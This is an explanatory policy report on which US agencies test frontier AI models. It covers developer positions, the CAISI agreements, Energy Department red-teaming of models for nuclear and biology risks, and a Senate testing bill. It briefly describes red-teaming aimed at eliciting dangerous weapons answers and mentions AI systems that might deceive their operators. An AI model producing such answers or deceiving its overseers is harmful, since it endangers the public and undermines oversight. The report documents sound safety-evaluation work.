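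The events of 2026 suggest that a civilian tester would give companies only limited protection. In June, the government effectively took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market by placing them under export controls, Fortune reported. It could have done so whichever agency had tested them. The request about GPT-5.6 came from two White House offices, neither of which is a testing agency. CNBC quoted a White House official as saying that the government doesn't approve AI releases. But a company that has just seen a competitor's models blocked may not feel free to refuse a request. Unclassified tests would help companies argue with the government, but a law limiting its power over releases would protect them more.

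The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA both sets the standard and applies it. That objection also applies to OpenAI's plan, under which CAISI would write the standards, test the models and certify the private assessors. The danger is smaller because CAISI could not block a release and other evaluators could check its work, but a mistaken standard could still spread through the whole system. Anthropic's framework answers the objection better, at least if legislators choose its stronger safeguards, under which an independent evaluator would assess the model, the agency would bring a case, and a court would decide.

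Civilian testing is also not fully independent of politics. In November 2026, the Associated Press reported that the Commerce center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The account, published by ABC News, relies on two anonymous former officials, and the White House did not respond to specific questions about the center. Critics feared officials might alter or mute the center's findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

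The center was already weak. In April, the government hired a director and fired him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been acting director since. The center also stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, and so lost much of the openness that makes civilian testing attractive. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped.

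OpenAI's proposed reporting line would not solve this problem, because the president can dismiss a Commerce secretary who defends an unwelcome finding. The NSA is no better protected, since its director also serves under the president. The publication rule in OpenAI's blueprint would probably help more, because developers would have to disclose CAISI's findings even if CAISI published nothing. The public would then depend on the company to report the findings accurately, unless CAISI could correct the company's account.

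## What have other developers said, and what role do companies give the Energy Department?

OpenAI and Anthropic have written at length about who should test their models. Google has discussed the question in some detail, Microsoft has discussed it briefly, and Meta, Amazon and xAI have said very little. Most of these companies have signed joint letters or testing agreements, but a signature is weaker evidence of what a company prefers than its own proposal, because a company may sign a letter at its trade association's request or an agreement under pressure from the White House.

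### Letters to Congress in 2024

The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wrote to Congress twice in 2024 asking it to authorize AISI by law. The Commerce Department had set the institute up on its own, so a later administration could close it. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the first letter on July 29, according to Gastfriend (2024), in *Leading Tech Advocacy and Industry Groups Call on Congress*. Google and Anthropic joined them in the second, which ITI and ARI (2024) sent to the leaders of both chambers on October 21, but xAI did not sign either letter.

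In the October letter, six leading developers asked Congress for a permanent institute at NIST, part of the Commerce Department, to do research and "pre-deployment testing and evaluation", with the money to run it. They did not ask Congress to require anyone to submit a model. They also didn't compare NIST with the NSA or the Energy Department, since the bills before Congress concerned only NIST. Dozens of other organizations signed too, from Lockheed Martin to Hugging Face, so the wording had to be general enough to suit them all. Congress had still not made the center permanent when OpenAI asked for the same thing in June 2026.

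### Google's 2025 submission

Google sent its advice on the AI Action Plan on March 13, 2025, the same day as OpenAI. Its *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) said that the Commerce Department and NIST "can lead" on creating voluntary technical evaluations for major AI risks. Google also suggested that they write guidelines for developing and securing more powerful models, research benchmarks and safeguards, and help a private evaluation industry grow. It did not mention AISI by name, although the institute's survival was in doubt that month.

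Google thought government testing was most valuable where the government has "unique expertise", as it does in national security, hacking, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google did not say what should happen if a model did badly in testing.

The most distinctive idea in Google's submission was "home government" testing. A developer whose models had abilities critical to national security would work with its own government on a narrow set of rigorous assessments, and other countries would accept the results. Google called this "test once, run everywhere". It would spare Google from repeating similar tests in every market, a problem the company complained about elsewhere in the submission.

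Under such a system, the choice of American agency would also matter abroad. A foreign government would probably accept published results from NIST more readily than a classified finding from the NSA. Google didn't make this argument, but it fits the company's choice of NIST. Relying on another country's tests fits less well with OpenAI's later wish to avoid a single gatekeeper, because one government's mistake could spread to every country that relied on its results.

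Google also asked for federal preemption of state laws that affect frontier models. OpenAI had offered cooperation with testing in return for relief from those laws, but Google's request did not include that condition, so even a developer that never worked with NIST would benefit.

### The Frontier Model Forum

A day later, the Frontier Model Forum (2025) proposed a larger role for the Energy Department. The Forum is an industry-supported nonprofit that works on frontier model security. Its members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It wrote that NIST and other research agencies, such as the national laboratories, were "well-positioned" to help refine the science of evaluation. It also suggested building test sites at places like Sandia National Laboratories, one of the Energy Department's nuclear weapons laboratories.

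The Forum supported voluntary evaluations by government experts before and after a model's release but did not name an agency to lead them. Its document comes closer than any other the companies have backed to putting NIST and the Energy Department on the same level. However, the Forum writes on behalf of six competitors, so it has good reason not to choose between agencies. Anthropic and Google each put the Commerce Department first in their own submissions that month, which are better evidence of what those two companies wanted.

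### The agreements of May 2026

Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI gave CAISI access to their models before and after release under the agreements announced on May 5, 2026. NIST explained in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that developers frequently provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards. A model with its safeguards in place may refuse a dangerous request it could carry out, and the testers would then learn little about its abilities.

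The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, and evaluators from across the government may take part. A weapons expert from a national laboratory could therefore examine a Google model under Google's agreement with CAISI. This is close to the "front door" OpenAI had asked for in 2025. Commerce Secretary Lutnick had made CAISI the industry's "primary point of contact" for testing, and NIST still used that phrase after the center became CAISSI, although Executive Order 14409 had by then given the NSA the central role in judging models' hacking ability.

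CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased state-of-the-art models. That figure covers all its work with developers, and NIST did not say how many of the tests involved these three companies or give their results. It said the agreements support "voluntary product improvements", which leaves each company to decide what to change.

Microsoft published the fullest statement of the three companies. *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* announced agreements with CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute. Microsoft planned to work with CAISI on adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately look for unexpected behavior and ways to misuse a model. Microsoft and CAISI would develop shared datasets and procedures so that other testers could reproduce the results.

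Microsoft also wrote that it wanted governments involved because testing for national security risks depends on expertise "uniquely held by institutions like CAISI", the UK institute and the agencies they work with. Microsoft went further than a signature by praising CAISI's competence in its own words. But it also praised the partner agencies, which could include the NSA and the national laboratories, so its statement isn't an argument for keeping testing away from them. Microsoft did not say whether testing should be mandatory or whether a bad result should stop a release.

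Tom Lue, Google DeepMind's vice president of frontier AI global affairs, confirmed the agreement in a LinkedIn post, according to California Insider's *Google, Microsoft, xAI Will Allow Government to Vet New AI Models*. xAI does not appear to have published a statement. It has agreed to let CAISI test its models, but that does not show that it prefers CAISI to another agency.

### Meta, Amazon and the smaller developers

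By late June 2026, Meta was the only major American developer that had not agreed to government reviews. The Trump administration had been emailing Meta to press it to submit its models, according to a New York Times report cited in *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026). Herald Business reported that a Meta spokesperson said the company was working through the details and hoped to sign an agreement with CAISI soon. A Commerce Department spokesperson called such talks normal business for CAISI.

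Meta did not say which details were delaying it, and it is unclear whether it later signed. Even if it did, a signature after weeks of pressure would be weak evidence of which agency Meta would have chosen. The October 2024 letter is better evidence because Meta signed it before any such campaign, but it is two years old and concerned an institute with a different name and mission.

Amazon seems to have made no statement of its own about which agency should test its models. It has supported a testing body at NIST only jointly with others, by signing both 2024 letters and as a member of the Frontier Model Forum.

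Smaller developers have been more concerned about the effect of testing on the market. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reported that some of them, including developers of open-source models, worried that the White House's unpublished framework would favor closed models that looked "government-approved". The framework reportedly covers only closed models that are state of the art and present national security risks, but a person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined either condition. Fortune also reported that various administration officials would run the reviews, not a single agency, so a developer might have had trouble finding out who would test its models.

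### Company tests with the Energy Department

Anthropic and OpenAI had both started working with the Energy Department before they signed with AISI in August 2024. Anthropic's partner was the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. From April 2024, NNSA staff "red teamed" Claude 3 Sonnet by trying to make it give dangerous answers about nuclear weapons. They later did the same with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

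Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that the testers worked in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model. Marina Favaro, who led Anthropic's national security policy, said the government had "unique expertise" needed to evaluate certain national security risks. Anthropic did not disclose the findings, so the public can't tell whether either model had information that would help someone build a weapon.

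The partners then built a tool whose results they could publish. In August 2025, Anthropic announced a classifier, an AI system that sorts worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. According to Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, NNSA drew on its red teaming to write a list of warning signs at a classification level that let it share them. Anthropic used the list to build the classifier and tested it on artificial conversations, which kept its users' data private. NNSA checked the classifier's labels, and Anthropic made corrections and repeated the process.

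In preliminary testing, the classifier caught 94.8% of the prompts about nuclear weapons and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. These figures imply that about 73% of the prompts were dangerous, because the 5.2% of dangerous prompts it missed account for all of its errors, which were 3.8% of all labels. FedScoop reported that the test used more than 300 prompts, so perhaps only 80 or 90 were harmless. With so few, a classifier that wrongly flags 2% of harmless conversations would still have nearly a one in five chance of flagging none. In real use, almost all conversations about nuclear topics are harmless, so a 2% error rate could produce more false alarms than correct ones.

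When Anthropic ran the classifier on a portion of Claude's real traffic, it wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly classified them as harmless. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic's own red team, whose members didn't know it was running. That is encouraging, but these prompts were deliberately alarming, and a careful weapons builder would write less obvious ones.

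OpenAI (2024) announced in July 2024 that it was working with Los Alamos National Laboratory to measure how much GPT-4o helped experts and novices with standard biology laboratory tasks, such as growing cells or putting foreign genes into an organism. The tasks were safe stand-ins for more dangerous work. Earlier tests had relied on written answers, but a person can describe a procedure correctly and still fail to carry it out in the lab. GPT-4o could also process voice and images, so a novice could show it the equipment through a camera and ask what had gone wrong.

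A year later, Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025) reported that AI had guided nonexperts as they learned to engineer *E. coli* to make insulin and then purify it. The laboratory concluded that AI can raise novices' skills in complex experiments, for good or malicious purposes. But its account gives no number of participants or success rate. It also doesn't mention a comparison group working without AI, so it is hard to tell how much GPT-4o helped beyond what a manual or web search would have.

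Companies also work with the laboratories on projects unrelated to testing for danger. Google's 2025 submission asked for partnerships with the laboratories to advance research. According to Mintz's *AI Washington Report August 2026 Edition* (2026), the White House announced more than $5 billion in July 2026 for the Genesis Mission, a program led by the Energy Department to speed up science with AI. Laboratories that use a company's model for physics or chemistry are its customers or research partners. OpenAI's work with Los Alamos was partly of this kind, since OpenAI also presented it as a way to help scientists use AI in the laboratory.

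### A specialist or a lead?

For nuclear weapons, Anthropic has in practice treated the Energy Department as the lead tester. It went directly to the department's National Nuclear Security Administration months before it had an agreement with the AI Safety Institute, and it hoped other developers would do the same. It had no real alternative, because so much of the relevant knowledge is classified.

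Anthropic's wider proposals give the department a smaller role. Its June 2026 framework assigns tests of hacking ability to a national AI safety institute. The department's laboratories' only part in those tests would be to supply "national-laboratory operational-technology testbeds". Operational technology is the equipment that controls physical systems such as power grids and water plants, and a testbed is a copy or model of such a system where testers can let an AI attack the controls without cutting off anyone's electricity. The laboratories would also receive developers' reports after serious safety incidents.

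Google likewise wanted partnerships with the laboratories on weapons and cybersecurity research while NIST led evaluations. Both companies therefore seem to see the Energy Department as a specialist partner. They might still accept having it in charge, a possibility they had little reason to discuss until September 2025.

### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

That month, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed putting the Energy Department in charge of testing. Their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would give the department 90 days after enactment to set up a testing program for systems trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the threshold in Anthropic's framework. The program would offer standardized, classified tests, including attempts to break a model's safeguards, and give each developer a formal report. It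 would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

Developers would have to take part and hand over whatever the Secretary of Energy requested for the program, which could include a model's code, training data and weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Anyone who released a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

The bill sets no standard that a model has to pass, so a developer whose model did badly could apparently still release it, provided the developer had taken part and supplied what the Secretary requested. OpenAI's 2026 blueprint also calls for mandatory testing without a veto. But the Secretary could in practice delay a release by asking for more material, and the bill has no deadline like the one OpenAI wanted for CAISI. The department would also have 360 days to recommend permanent oversight, including licensing requirements,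 and the program would develop options for responding to superintelligence, which could include nationalization.

The Energy Department's nuclear expertise, classified facilities and powerful computers are good reasons to give it a large part in testing. But the bill would also have it collect data on whether AI systems might deceive their operators, erode civil liberties or damage labor markets. Nuclear expertise is not much help with those questions, so the department would have to hire or borrow other specialists, as CAISI does now.

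Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the bill in *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, although the group had helped organize the 2024 letters in favor of AISI. No frontier developer appears to have taken a public position on the bill. Developers have reason to dislike giving any agency their weights and training data, so opposition to the bill would not show that they objected to the Energy Department. They may have seen no need to comment on a stalled bill. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* lists no action after its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced.
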